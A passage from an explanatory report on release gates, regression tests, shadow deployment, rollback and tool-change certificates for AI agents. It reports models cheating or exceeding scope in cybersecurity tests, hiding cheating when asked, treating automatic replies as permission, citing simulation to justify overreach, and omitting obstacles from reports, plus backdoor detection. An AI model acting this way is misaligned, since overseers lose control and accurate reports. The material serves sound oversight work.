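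The tasks were also very short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens (pieces of words) depending on the model, and the preprint lists agents that take hundreds of steps as untested. The statistics are mostly standard, and a team can use them with some confidence. There is much less evidence for the fingerprints and for savings on realistic work.

### Where to set the threshold

The gate should have different thresholds for different kinds of failure, because sending one customer's details to another could harm the company far more than a slightly clumsy email would. The team might accept a decline of up to 5 points in ordinary quality, but one attempt in testing at any action on the profile's prohibited list should be enough to stop the release.

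Success and conduct also need separate scores. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat by doing something prohibited or out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs. A test that checked only task completion could count a successful cheat as a pass, and a new version could raise its score by cheating more often. Regression tests can't solve the larger problem of agents overreaching with approved tools, but they should at least record when it happens.

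Small declines can also add up. If the gate compares each version only with the one before it and allows a 2-point decline, the success rate could fall from 90% to 70% over ten releases without any release failing the check. The gate can prevent this by keeping a fixed minimum or by always comparing with the last version that someone approved on its merits.

Before it sees any results, the team should choose its thresholds and decide what happens after a failure. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of catching a real decline. If the team repeats a failed test until it passes, the worse version has a 49% chance of getting through within three attempts. The team can avoid this by combining the results of all attempts.

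### When a model does the grading

Teams can check some results with exact rules, such as whether the agent looked up the right ticket. But there are many good ways to write an email to a customer, so teams often use another language model to grade that kind of output. The grading model's mistakes make real changes in the agent's behaviour harder to detect.

Suppose the grader is right 90% of the time, whether the answer is good or bad. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would score 82%, because the grader rejects some good answers and accepts some bad ones. An agent with a true rate of 80% would score 74%. The 10-point gap shrinks to 8 points, and the test needs about 330 runs of each version instead of 155. *AgentAssay* recommends using exact rules where possible and averaging several gradings elsewhere. Averaging reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of mistakes the grader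 makes every time, such as scoring long emails too highly.

A grader may also work less well on a new model than on the old one. Souly and colleagues used language models to grade their runs and checked the grading by hand. They found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models that their tools sometimes missed places where it called its surroundings simulated. A team that changes models should therefore have people grade a sample from both versions. It should also use the same grader for both, since a different grader could itself change the scores.

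The grader should work from the log of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. According to Axios, the models in AISI's tests often failed to admit to cheating when asked afterwards.

Unfinished runs also need to be counted separately. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) compared how often several models took unsanctioned actions. Opus 4.8 frequently reached the limit on how much text it could handle, so its true rate may be higher than the measured one. If a slower new version runs out of time before it does anything wrong, the test hasn't shown that it is safer.

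### Stale tests and conflicting tests

Test sets usually come from past failures. OpenAI, for example, uses regression tests to check that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) found in earlier testing. Old problems do come back, so these tests are worth running, but they can't reveal a new kind of failure. AISI's test also started from past incidents, and Souly and colleagues think it very unlikely that they found every relevant kind of bad behaviour.

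A test set can also become too easy. If both versions get everything right, their scores are identical even if their behaviour differs, as happened in the *AgentAssay* experiments. Developers may adjust a prompt until it passes the familiar tests, which raises the scores more than the quality. The support team could replace part of its set with recent tickets every month and keep some tests hidden from the prompt's developers.

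A team can check whether its tests would detect a problem by deliberately introducing one. *AgentAssay* suggests changing the agent, for example by removing one of its tools or one instruction from its prompt, and counting how many such changes the tests detect. If someone deletes "never share another customer's details" and every test still passes, no test covers that instruction.

The choice of tests can even change which version appears to behave better. AISI found more unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, gives OpenAI's figures from one comparison, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results could be correct, because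 the models faced different situations. AISI gave them hard tasks on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access that appeared to be on by accident.

A gate using either test alone would have given a clear result, but the two results would have been opposite. A company should therefore choose scenarios that resemble its own use of the agent, and add some in which the agent is stuck, has conflicting instructions or has found a tempting shortcut.

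### Models that recognise tests

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. Souly and colleagues call this problem simulation awareness and consider it the main limitation of their results.

GPT-6 Astra often wrote about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified going out of scope by saying it was in a simulation. It seemed to do this more often than the two older models, which may explain part of the increase. But the researchers aren't sure that the stated reason was the real one. Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was false. In one case it concluded that a 64-character string was fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

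AISI made its simulation more realistic by giving the model that ran it tools to avoid simple errors, and by letting it go back and correct mistakes. A company can more easily get realistic tests by using its old tickets with customers' personal details removed, although a model may still notice that the dates are months old. A better check is to compare the test results with the agent's behaviour on live work. A large gap would suggest that the tests are unrealistic or that the model recognises them.

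### From the sandbox to live use

Even a good test set leaves out situations that come up in live use, so a team can introduce a new version in stages. Qin, Luan and colleagues tested such a process on a simulated robot arm in *Governed Capability Evolution* (preprint, April 2026). In their system, the agent stays the same but gets new versions of its skills.

Each new version goes through these stages:

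1. Validation checks that the rest of the system can still call the new version and that existing rules still constrain it.
2. In a sandbox, an isolated test environment, the new version can act without affecting anything outside.
3. In shadow deployment, it receives live inputs, but its actions don't take effect.
4. The system activates it if it has met the conditions.
5. Monitoring continues after activation.
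6. If something goes wrong, the system rolls back to the previous version.

The behavioural checks test for unsafe or unwanted changes in what the new version does. A separate check tests whether rollback, emergency stops and other recovery features will still work after the upgrade. This check is easy to forget because recovery features aren't used in normal operation.

The experiment covered six rounds of upgrades and was repeated with 15 random seeds, which vary the starting conditions. When every new version went straight into use, the arm succeeded at 72.9% of its tasks, but unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With the staged process, it succeeded at 67.4% of its tasks and had no unsafe activations. Shadow deployment revealed 40% of the regressions that the sandbox alone had missed. When behaviour drifted after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases.

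The staged process lowered success by 5.5 points, which seems worthwhile if it keeps a robot arm from breaking its safety rules. Zero unsafe activations is a strong result, but the sample is small. If each round involved one upgrade, there were 90 decisions, and zero in 90 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The rollback result is the most concerning, since about one attempt in five failed even in a simulation.

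#### How far this applies to office and coding agents

The order of the stages should work for other agents, but the percentages probably won't carry over. The researchers chose the upgrades and deliberately gave some of them unsafe behaviour or excessive permissions, so the 60% partly reflects that choice. The arm's "live" environment was also a simulation, so it resembled the sandbox more closely than a real office would. Shadow deployment might find more in an office, because customers are less predictable than simulated objects. No published experiment seems to have measured this.

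Coding agents are easier to check because a new version can work on a copy of the code while the old one does the real job. The team can then compare the two results and delete the copy. This is harder when the agent can publish a package, change a live database or message a colleague.

Version 1 of the support agent also suits shadow deployment, because it only writes drafts. The new model can draft a reply to every incoming ticket, and the team can compare its drafts with the emails that support staff sent. Because nobody sends the new model's drafts, the team gets realistic test results without risking a bad email to a customer.

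#### Why shadow runs are hard when actions change the world

Suppose the agent can issue refunds. In a shadow run, the refund tool mustn't pay out money, but it has to return something. If it returns an error, the agent may try another method or apologise to the customer, which it wouldn't have done in live use. If it falsely reports success, the agent may look up the order, see no refund and try again. The team could build a fake payment system that remembers each pretend refund, but then it would be testing the agent in a simulation again.

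Other people's reactions cause a similar problem. If the old version asks a customer for an order number and the new version would have asked for a photo, the customer's reply answers the old version's question. After that, the shadow run doesn't show how the new version's conversation would have gone. Shadow runs are therefore most reliable for the first action that would have changed something. It is often best to record that action, stop the run and have someone judge whether the action was right.

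Requests for approval also need a realistic answer. AISI's test software replied to every question from a model with the same automatic message, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In the ten scenarios with the most misconduct, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs and treated the automatic reply as permission in 44%. The two older models never asked, so this weakness in the test setup appeared only with the new model. A sandbox or shadow system should refuse such requests unless the team has set up a reply like the one a real reviewer would give.

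A shadow run can have side effects even when the agent only reads. Opening a ticket may mark it as read, and searching an outside service sends it the search terms. If the new model comes from a different provider, the shadow run sends that provider real customers' messages. The profile comparison and any decisions about data therefore have to come before the shadow run.

#### Gradual release

After the shadow run, the team can do a canary release, giving the new version a small share of real work and increasing that share in steps. This shows how customers respond to the new version, which a shadow run can't do, and limits how many customers a mistake can affect.

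The team should assign tickets at random, because a new version that gets only simple ones will look better than it is. Each customer should stay with the same version for a whole conversation. Staff can continue to approve risky actions until the results are in.

Sending only a small share of tickets to the new version also slows the results. If the company gets 2,000 tickets a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, that version handles 100 a day. Provided someone grades them, the team would have enough tickets in about two days to detect a drop from 90% to 80%. An error that occurs once in 1,000 tickets would appear about once every ten days. A one-day trial could therefore catch a badly broken version but would reveal little about rare errors. The team should decide in advance how long each step lasts and which results would end the trial.

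#### Rollback

Rolling back an agent doesn't undo what the new version did. The refunds it issued have left the company's account, and customers have read the emails it sent. For actions like these, a low limit on each refund or on the daily total during the gradual release protects the company better than a fast rollback.

The agent's memory can also cause problems after a rollback. The old version may act on misleading notes that the new version wrote about a customer, or it may be unable to read notes that the new version stored in a different format. The team should either save a copy of the memory before the release or label each note with the version that wrote it, so that the team can remove the new version's notes. It should also practise the rollback with conversations still open, because customers in the middle of one will need an answer from whichever version is running.

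## How are changes caught that never pass through the pipeline?

A release gate runs only when someone releases a new version, but the support agent can change between releases because other people control parts of it. The company that hosts the documentation search can add a tool to its server, the model's provider can update the model, and an administrator can let the agent's database login read another table. The agent can also change itself by saving notes or installing a skill, a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for one kind of task. None of these changes updates the approved profile, so the profile no longer describes the agent accurately.

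Different controls suit different changes:

| Change without a release | Controls that can prevent or detect it |
|---|---|
| A server adds or edits a tool | A fixed list of permitted tools; comparison with stored definitions at start-up and at each call |
| A provider updates a hosted model | A dated model release instead of a name that always means the latest one; the same test prompts every night |
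| An administrator widens a credential | Scheduled comparison of live permissions with the profile |
| The agent saves notes or installs a skill | A skills folder the agent can't write to; a hash of that folder at start-up; end dates for notes |
| Someone puts a new kind of data in an approved source | Scheduled checks of the source's structure and contents; an end date for the data owner's approval |

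Pinning a model version prevents it from changing, at least for a while. If the support agent is set to use a dated release of its model, the provider's next update doesn't reach it until the team edits the setting, and that edit goes through the pipeline. But providers eventually retire old releases, so the team has to test a replacement before that happens.

Credentials are harder to pin because their permissions sit in another system. The company can run a nightly job that repeats the pipeline's query for everything the login can read and compares the result with the profile. At 2,000 tickets a day, an agent whose login had gained extra permissions would handle about 1,000 tickets on average before a nightly job caught the change, or about 40 before an hourly job did.

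New data in an approved source is probably the hardest change to notice. Suppose the billing team adds a column of bank details to the ticket table. The tool, the login and the table's name stay the same, and the column inherits the table's label. A scheduled job can list new columns and search a sample of rows for values that look like account numbers, but it will miss some. Putting an end date on the data owner's approval helps, because the owner then has to review the table again even if no check has found anything.

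### How news of a changed tool reaches the agent

An MCP server can send a notice when its list of tools changes. GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint* quotes an earlier version of the specification, under which a server that has announced support for the notice "SHOULD" send it. In technical standards, "should" means a recommendation, not a requirement, so a server with a reason not to send the notice can still comply.

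Since the July 2026 revision, the client (the software on the agent's side) must also open a stream to get these notices, according to the Model Context Protocol developer documentation. The Model Context Protocol blog adds that clients choose each type of notice separately. Some clients may ignore the notice altogether. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, users complain that the editor doesn't act on it during a session. This partly helps a gate, because new tools stay out of the agent's reach until a restart, but the restart then brings them in without any decision to allow them.

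The agent's software should therefore fetch the tool list itself and compare it with the stored definitions. Checking only at start-up isn't enough, because the Cursor thread describes servers that offer a single tool at first and add the rest once the agent asks for them or the user logs in. Every start-up comparison would find that one tool and pass. The July revision should make this rarer. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), a server's tools no longer vary from one connection to another, so a comparison program should get the same list as the live agent, though the list can still change from one hour to the next.

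Clients can also save the list instead of fetching it for every call. Before the July release, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that clients may keep it for as long as the server allows. If the server allows a day, a comparison that uses the saved list could miss a tool's new definition for that long. The team should set its own, shorter limit for the comparison.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argues that systems should decide whether to authorize each tool call instead of trusting a broad credential the agent received at start-up. It also names runtime enforcement as one of the two main gaps in the field.

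When a comparison finds a difference, the team's software can hide a tool that is missing from the profile and disable one whose definition has changed, while the agent keeps running with its other tools. Someone then decides whether to amend the profile, as they would for a release.

### Capability-bound certificates

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a stricter response, in which an agent loses access to every credential if its tools change. The March 2026 preprint starts from a weakness in ordinary certificates, the signed files that websites and other systems use to prove their identity. If an approved coding agent adds a web browser from a plug-in marketplace, its certificate remains valid because the certificate doesn't depend on the agent's tools.

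Zhou's method ties the two together:

1. At approval, a program lists every tool the agent has, with its name, version, permissions and a hash of its code.
2. The program puts the list in canonical form and computes one hash of the whole list.
3. A person or organisation signs a certificate that contains this hash. The certificate also names the model's provider and version, sets limits such as the most sensitive credential the agent may use, and has an end date.
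4. Whenever the agent asks for a credential, a verifier checks the signatures back to a trusted source and recomputes the hash from the tools the agent has at that moment.
5. If the two hashes differ, the verifier refuses. It also refuses if the credential is too sensitive for this agent or if someone has revoked the certificate.

```text
H_approved = SHA-256(canonical(tools at approval))
H_now      = SHA-256(canonical(tools at the time of access))

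access requires H_now = H_approved
```

The refusal covers every credential, including those unrelated to the changed tool. If the documentation server added a tool and the agent's software loaded it, the support agent could no longer read tickets. That is safe, but it lets an outside company stop the agent by accident.

The verifier's list of tools also has to come from software outside the agent's control, because a compromised agent could report only its approved tools and leave out a new one. A proxy program running between the agent and its MCP servers could compile the list, and Zhou built one as a demonstration.

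The check takes very little time. On an ordinary laptop chip, hashing a list of 10 tools took about 5 microseconds, and hashing 100 took about 52. All the checks together added about 0.62 milliseconds to an MCP call, which typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. Most of the added time was spent writing a signed record of the call. In a test with five agents and a real model, the overhead was about 10 milliseconds in a run of about 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%.

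Zhou then staged seven attacks on the five agents, and the system detected all of them. In one, an agent gained a tool that wasn't in its certificate. In another, an approved tool's code changed but its name and version stayed the same. In a third, an agent ran Claude Haiku 4.5 although its certificate named Claude Sonnet 4. The other four involved two kinds of improper delegation, an altered log, and an agent that returned an attacker's text instead of its model's answer.

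This is decent evidence that the parts work together. But Zhou designed the attacks, and each one breaks a rule that the system checks directly. Nine further scenarios exist only as unit tests. The system also raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.3%. This is unsurprising, because an unchanged list always gives the same hash. In practice, the nuisance would come from harmless updates, which the system refuses by design and Zhou doesn't count as false alarms.

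### The same description with different code

Zhou hashes the source code of open-source tools. The code of a closed tool isn't available, so the hash covers only its public description: the tool's name, version and request format. Suppose the company that hosts the documentation search starts keeping every query and selling it to advertisers. The description can stay the same, so the hashes match and the verifier allows access. An MCP notice wouldn't help either, because the list of tools hasn't changed.

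Zhou acknowledges this gap and suggests replay as a second check. A verifier reruns the agent's declared model and tools on a recorded input and compares the new output with the old. This might reveal that a search tool has begun to return different results, but it can't reveal that the queries are being sold, because the results stay the same. A company that has to rule that out can run its own copy of the tool, if the maker allows it, or send the outside tool less information.

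Replay is more useful for hosted models. They have the same gap, since the certificate contains only the model's name and version, and a provider could change the model without changing either. Rerunning the declared model would then compare the altered model with itself. The team can avoid this by saving the model's answers to a set of prompts on the day of approval, then repeating the prompts every night and comparing the new answers with the saved ones.

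How well that works depends on how repeatable the model is. Zhou sent the same prompts several times to nine models from seven providers, with the randomness setting at zero, and measured the share of characters that matched, position by position, between answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the same prompt scored 0.987, but Kimi K2.5's scored only 0.169. Answers from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average. A different model served under Haiku's name would therefore be obvious, but one served under Kimi's could pass for ordinary variation.

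A model can also match on the test prompts but differ on others. By Zhou's formula, if all 50 test prompts match, the team can be 99% confident only that at most about 9% of similar prompts would get a clearly different answer. With 200 matches, the limit falls to 2.3%.

In another experiment, Zhou trained hidden backdoors into three small open models, and replay detected at least 90% of them in every configuration. These backdoors were easy to detect because the altered models' answers resembled the originals' less (0.057) than answers from different providers usually resemble each other. Zhou acknowledges that more sophisticated attacks may be harder to find.

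A mismatch is a reason to run the behavioural regression tests that a release would have triggered, but it doesn't show that the new model is worse.

### What should void an approval?

All of these checks need a rule about which changes end an approval. Under Zhou's rule, an approval ends when the agent's tools, permissions or model change, but not when the agent gains new memories, preferences or messages. Zhou argues that the tools determine what the agent can do and rarely change, whereas memories, preferences and messages change with every conversation.

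Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that comparing tool lists can miss important changes and flag harmless ones. A tool may start calling a different remote service while its entry in the list stays the same, and a new version of a tool may do nothing the old one couldn't. In their clearest example, a coding agent moves from editing and testing files locally to publishing them. Its model, tools and permissions are unchanged, but its next mistake could affect other people.

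Memory is another difficulty for Zhou's rule. Suppose a customer writes that the company always pays for return shipping, and the support agent saves this as a general rule. Its later drafts may promise free returns to everyone, even though its tools still match the certificate. Zhang and Zhang would treat the saved rule differently from a detail the agent uses in one answer, because the saved rule can influence later actions.

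Ending the agent's approval whenever its state changes would catch the saved rule, but it would also make the agent useless. If the agent saves one note per ticket, it would lose its approval 2,000 times a day.

The alternatives treat the same events quite differently:

| Event | Any change of tools ends the approval | Any change of state ends it | Only changes that bear on authority count |
|---|---|---|---|
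| The agent gets a tool for deleting customers | ends | ends | ends, or the new tool stays off |
| The documentation search gets a harmless update | ends | ends | continues |
| The agent saves a note about one ticket | continues | ends | continues |
| The agent saves a customer's claim as a general rule | continues | ends | ends, if someone has listed saved rules as relevant |
| Someone switches off the logs | continues | ends | ends, if someone has listed logs as relevant |

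#### A fixed ceiling and a list of survivable changes

Zhang and Zhang propose a version of the third rule in which the user sets two limits at approval. The effect ceiling is everything the agent could ever do under this approval. The transition envelope is the list of changes that can be made without invalidating the approval.

For the support agent, the ceiling might include refunds of up to $50, even though the agent can't issue refunds yet. Good test results could later activate refunds, because the head of finance has already agreed to that possibility, but they couldn't raise the limit to $100. The envelope might allow new notes about open tickets but not a new model provider. If the provider changed, the monitor would suspend the approval, even when the agent's next action was well below the ceiling.

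In symbols, where ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets:

```text
active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling
```

The second line is the core of a proof that the agent can't exceed its ceiling. The proof holds only if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action, any agent the first one delegates to also stays within a ceiling the user has set, and each request covers everything the action will do. The last condition is the hardest to meet. For example, a search tool that also sells the queries has effects that the request doesn't cover, so the first ⊆ fails. The proof is sound, but it has the same problem with closed tools as Zhou's certificates.

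Zhang and Zhang present a formal model and no experiments. They suggest a first study should measure how often harmless changes suspend an agent and how often users have to approve it again. A team would need those numbers to choose between the rules, but nobody seems to have published them.

#### Recording the reasons for an approval

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) tries to avoid needless interruptions by recording what each permission relies on. If the support agent may send emails because model A passed a certain test, replacing model A removes the reason for that permission, and software recalculates what the agent may do. A change to something no permission relies on doesn't affect what the agent may do.

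The design also covers approved actions that are still waiting to run. The agent's authority has a version number that goes up only when the authority changes, and each action carries the number that was current when it was approved. Suppose the agent gets approval for a $40 refund under number 41, and the payment waits in a queue. The head of finance then lowers the limit to $20, which raises the number to 42. When the payment's turn comes, the software finds the old number and refuses the payment. One number covers all of the agent's authority, so an unrelated email in the queue would also need a new approval.

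Shajari tested a prototype on a simulated trading system. The prototype reduced the agent's authority when a new model replaced the one that earlier evaluations covered, but left it unchanged when a dashboard's colour theme changed. It also rejected an order with an outdated number before the order reached the simulated broker.

In another test, the agent stayed the same but the market moved outside the conditions of its earlier evaluation. The agent could no longer trade live on its own, and its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000. It could still propose simulated trades for a person to approve, and it regained its authority when the market returned to normal. Under a more tolerant policy, the agent could still trade live up to $5,000 after the same kind of change, so an organisation has to decide how cautious to be.

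These tests show that the program follows its configuration in one domain, where somebody had already declared what each permission relied on. The irrelevant change tested, to a dashboard's colours, was about as easy a case as possible. Shajari didn't test a change that bears on a permission but turns out to leave the agent's authority as it was, which may be a common source of needless reviews. The tests also don't show that the software can find a dependency nobody declared. If the team forgets to record that the email permission relied on tests of model A, the software will treat a new model as irrelevant to that permission.

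### How many interruptions are acceptable?

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because each one takes less than 100 microseconds. The computing time is negligible, but the preprint also requires a person or organisation to explicitly authorise every changed set of tools. If each operation needed a decision, there would be two decisions per working day.

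Zhou suggests reducing the load by accepting a range of versions for each tool and renewing short-lived certificates automatically. Both measures save work by removing a person from the process. With a version range, a new release of the documentation search could go into use before anyone had examined it.

It makes more sense to use the hash only to detect changes, and to have a person review only those that the release gate's comparison labels as wider or unclear. A harmless update to a tool with readable code would then not interrupt anyone. Changes to safeguards, such as logs or approval rules, should suspend the agent at once, as Zhang and Zhang also recommend. Suspension is the better default for kinds of change nobody has classified, because a rule that ignores unlisted changes works only if someone has predicted every important one.

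An interruption does much less harm if the agent can keep doing part of its job. A support agent that loses its approval for refunds can go back to drafting replies while staff handle the payments, so an hour's wait for the head of finance matters little. An agent that answers customers alone at night has no such fallback, so its team has more reason to pin everything it can.

Some changes will escape all of these checks, so the approval should also expire. Software can renew a certificate every day as long as the hashes match, but a person should renew the approval behind it. None of these papers tests how long an approval should last. A team could start by reviewing the most dangerous permissions every three months and the rest once a year, then shorten the intervals if the reviews keep finding changes nobody knew about.

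## Who uses such gates, and what do regulators ask for?

Nobody seems to have published how many organisations compare new agent versions with an approved profile. Tools such as Agents Shipgate and AWS's check for new access can make this comparison, but their makers don't report how many teams use them to block releases. The available evidence is vendors' advice, a few companies' accounts of how they control their agents, and one assessment of public code.

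### What cloud providers advise

AWS recommends most parts of a release gate, but on separate pages of its guidance. Its pipeline advice includes a security scan of the candidate's permissions, but AWS doesn't explain there what to compare them with. It covers that on its configuration drift page, where it advises teams to keep an approved baseline in the same code files that create the agent's infrastructure, so that a program can compare the running system with it. Drift detection can't work if the approved settings exist only on a wiki page or in an administrator's console.

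Prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions often don't fit in those files. AWS recommends keeping them in a separate store with a version history and restricted access, and requiring a written justification and a sign-off for any change to the live agent. It also suggests taking regular snapshots of the development, test and live environments and investigating any difference between them that no approved change explains. This can reveal drift that builds up over months. Comparing the environments only with each other would miss a database login with broader access that was added to all three, so the team also has to compare each one with the baseline.

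AWS suggests setting the first thresholds for behavioural tests at the current version's level and tightening them as the agent's record improves. It also tells teams to trigger a rollback on purpose while checking the pipeline, because their first rollback might otherwise happen during an incident.

This is sensible advice, but it isn't evidence that teams follow it or that it works. AWS says staged releases and automatic rollback shorten incident response from hours to minutes, but gives no data. Many of the steps also use AWS's paid services.

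Some advice describes products that don't fully exist yet. The playbook *Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* sets out four gates between an agent's design and its live use, and requires a declaration of data sources at the first. The Microsoft feature it relies on was still in preview in January 2026. The playbook's sample script for finding agents without the required paperwork uses commands that, according to the playbook, did not exist.

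### What companies report doing

The most detailed first-hand account comes from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), in a case study that IMDA published. GovTech gave its own developers two coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. In the first phase, the agents could work only on lower-risk systems and use only their built-in functions, without connecting to MCP servers, while GovTech set up central logging and a process for approving those servers. The second phase, which was just beginning in May 2026, lets developers connect their agents to approved servers, starting with one for the design program Figma.

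New tools therefore reach GovTech's agents only after someone has decided to allow them, which is also the purpose of a release gate. But the case study describes a list that people extend step by step, and doesn't mention comparing versions automatically. GovTech also relaxed some controls after the first phase. Developers can now choose a sandbox in which an agent runs some commands without asking, so people have fewer commands to approve.

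In another of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited, using seven user accounts and four data domains. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and tried to reach forbidden data over several turns, for example by asking about a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property data. They compared the answers with those that an authorised account received. Repeating this test for every new version could reveal leaks that a comparison of permissions would miss, because an agent may be allowed to access data that a particular user must not see.

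Other companies deliberately give their agents wide access. Stability Solutions runs 26 internal agents across almost all its departments and wants them to have as much information as possible so that they can coordinate work between teams. A gate that blocked every new data domain would conflict with that aim. But when the company built an agent for outsiders, it gave the agent a separate set of selected data and had employees check messages before the agent received them.

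These cases come from organisations that agreed to appear in a government publication. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) gives a somewhat wider view, based on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development. In seven of the companies, the most advanced regular use was an assistant that helps a developer write or explain code. Four used agents for limited tasks such as code review, and one used several agents that pass work to each other.

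All four companies with limited-task agents required a person to at least verify the results, and one that works under safety regulation required two evaluators for code review. The researchers call human evaluation "the trusted gate and a deployment bottleneck" because evaluators find it harder to keep up as agents produce more.

That gate checks an agent's output. The paper doesn't describe how the companies approve a new version of the agent, though it suggests they would struggle to add another manual review. One company's practice is closer to an approved profile. It needed to be able to identify and access old model versions to reproduce earlier results, and this became a contractual concern when an outside vendor supplied the model.

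The interviews probably overstate how far companies in general have progressed, because the researchers recruited participants through professional networks and reached people who already knew a good deal about AI.

### How common are the basic safeguards?

A profile comparison is more useful if the agent's parts stay fixed between releases and its permissions are already narrow. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 public agent projects on 40 engineering practices, several of which concern these conditions. For each project, three language-model judges read a selection of the code and documentation and scored each practice from 0 to 3, where 2 means "adequate". None of the 40 practices is a comparison with an approved profile, so the study doesn't measure how many projects use release gates.

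| Practice | Adequate or better | Below adequate | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software dependencies and outside tools pinned to versions | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| Permissions and data access limited to the task | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Actions with real effects need approval or have other limits | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Automated tests exist | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Tests run automatically on each change | 13 | 3 | 14 |
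| Model versions and prompts pinned or versioned | 27 | 1 | 2 |
| Releases numbered and their changes described | 6 | 23 | 1 |

The figure for pinned dependencies is probably too low. Seven of the projects are frameworks for building agents, and developers of such libraries often leave version ranges open so that the library works alongside others. Naik and colleagues plan to stop marking libraries down for this and to start counting version files in subfolders, which their program missed.

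The figure for models and prompts is probably too high. In the next version of the method, only dated model releases or versioned prompts will count as adequate, and only projects that also test behaviour after each change will get the top rating. No judge gave any project the top rating for this practice.

The judges lacked evidence on whether almost half the projects run tests on each change, so the number that do could be anywhere from 13 to 27 of the 30 (43% to 90%).

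The result on permissions is more informative because the judges agreed fairly well and had evidence for 28 projects, half of which fell short. But Naik and colleagues looked only at public code, and a company can deploy the same agent with a login that allows much less.

Some agent frameworks include safeguards that are off by default. LangGraph, a popular framework, can make an agent wait for a person's approval, but only if a team turns this on. In two other frameworks, a limit on the number of steps and a sandbox for running code are also off by default. A company that builds on one of these frameworks can't assume that its agent has the safeguards described in the documentation.

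All these counts could change with a different choice of evidence. When a second set of judges rated 22 of the projects, in most cases from a different selection of files, they changed about 25% of the ratings or moved them into or out of "not enough evidence". The sample includes only Python projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, and the researchers revised their rules after seeing the first results. They say the findings describe their method, not the quality of the projects.

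AgentStripes combines its ratings into a level from 0 to 7. The level applies to one release and expires when the next one comes out. Naik and colleagues advise against using a level to accept an agent for deployment.

### How AI laboratories decide whether to release a model

AI laboratories have their own release gates, but these apply to models rather than agents. When OpenAI releases or withholds a model, the decision affects every customer at once, whatever tools and data their agents have.

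The decision to release a model depends partly on its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to add stronger safeguards before it released the model.

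A model's conduct can also stop its release. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also failed to report accurately what it had done.

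Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. But it sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within the permitted scope.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI states in its safety documentation that GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter version, Sol, more often omit obstacles they met from reports on their work. In early tests, they were also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what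 the models refuse and said it was investigating the omissions.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting. It may have judged the problem in GPT-6.2 to be milder, but the public accounts don't give a threshold that would explain why one model passed and the other didn't, so outsiders can't check the decisions against a rule.

A company that uses these models still needs its own gate after the laboratory's. If the support agent moves from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the team should test whether it still mentions failed searches when it drafts a reply, since OpenAI has reported a decline in that area. Infobae also notes that tighter default restrictions make the GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work, so an upgrade that improves most agents could make a security team's agent worse.

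Laboratories also have stages before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research in sandboxes, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. To compare model generations, OpenAI uses fixed tests for problems such as acting without permission or exceeding the access it was given, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). These tests closely resemble the behavioural regression tests a company would run on its own agent, but their scenarios can't include that company's tools or customers.

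### What the rules require

No regulator seems to require companies to compare agent profiles in a release pipeline. The closest rules concern changes to a system after its approval, and they differ in who has to follow them:

| Text | Is it binding? | Who it covers | What it asks for after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework, version 1.5 | No | Organisations that deploy agents | A review suited to the type of change |
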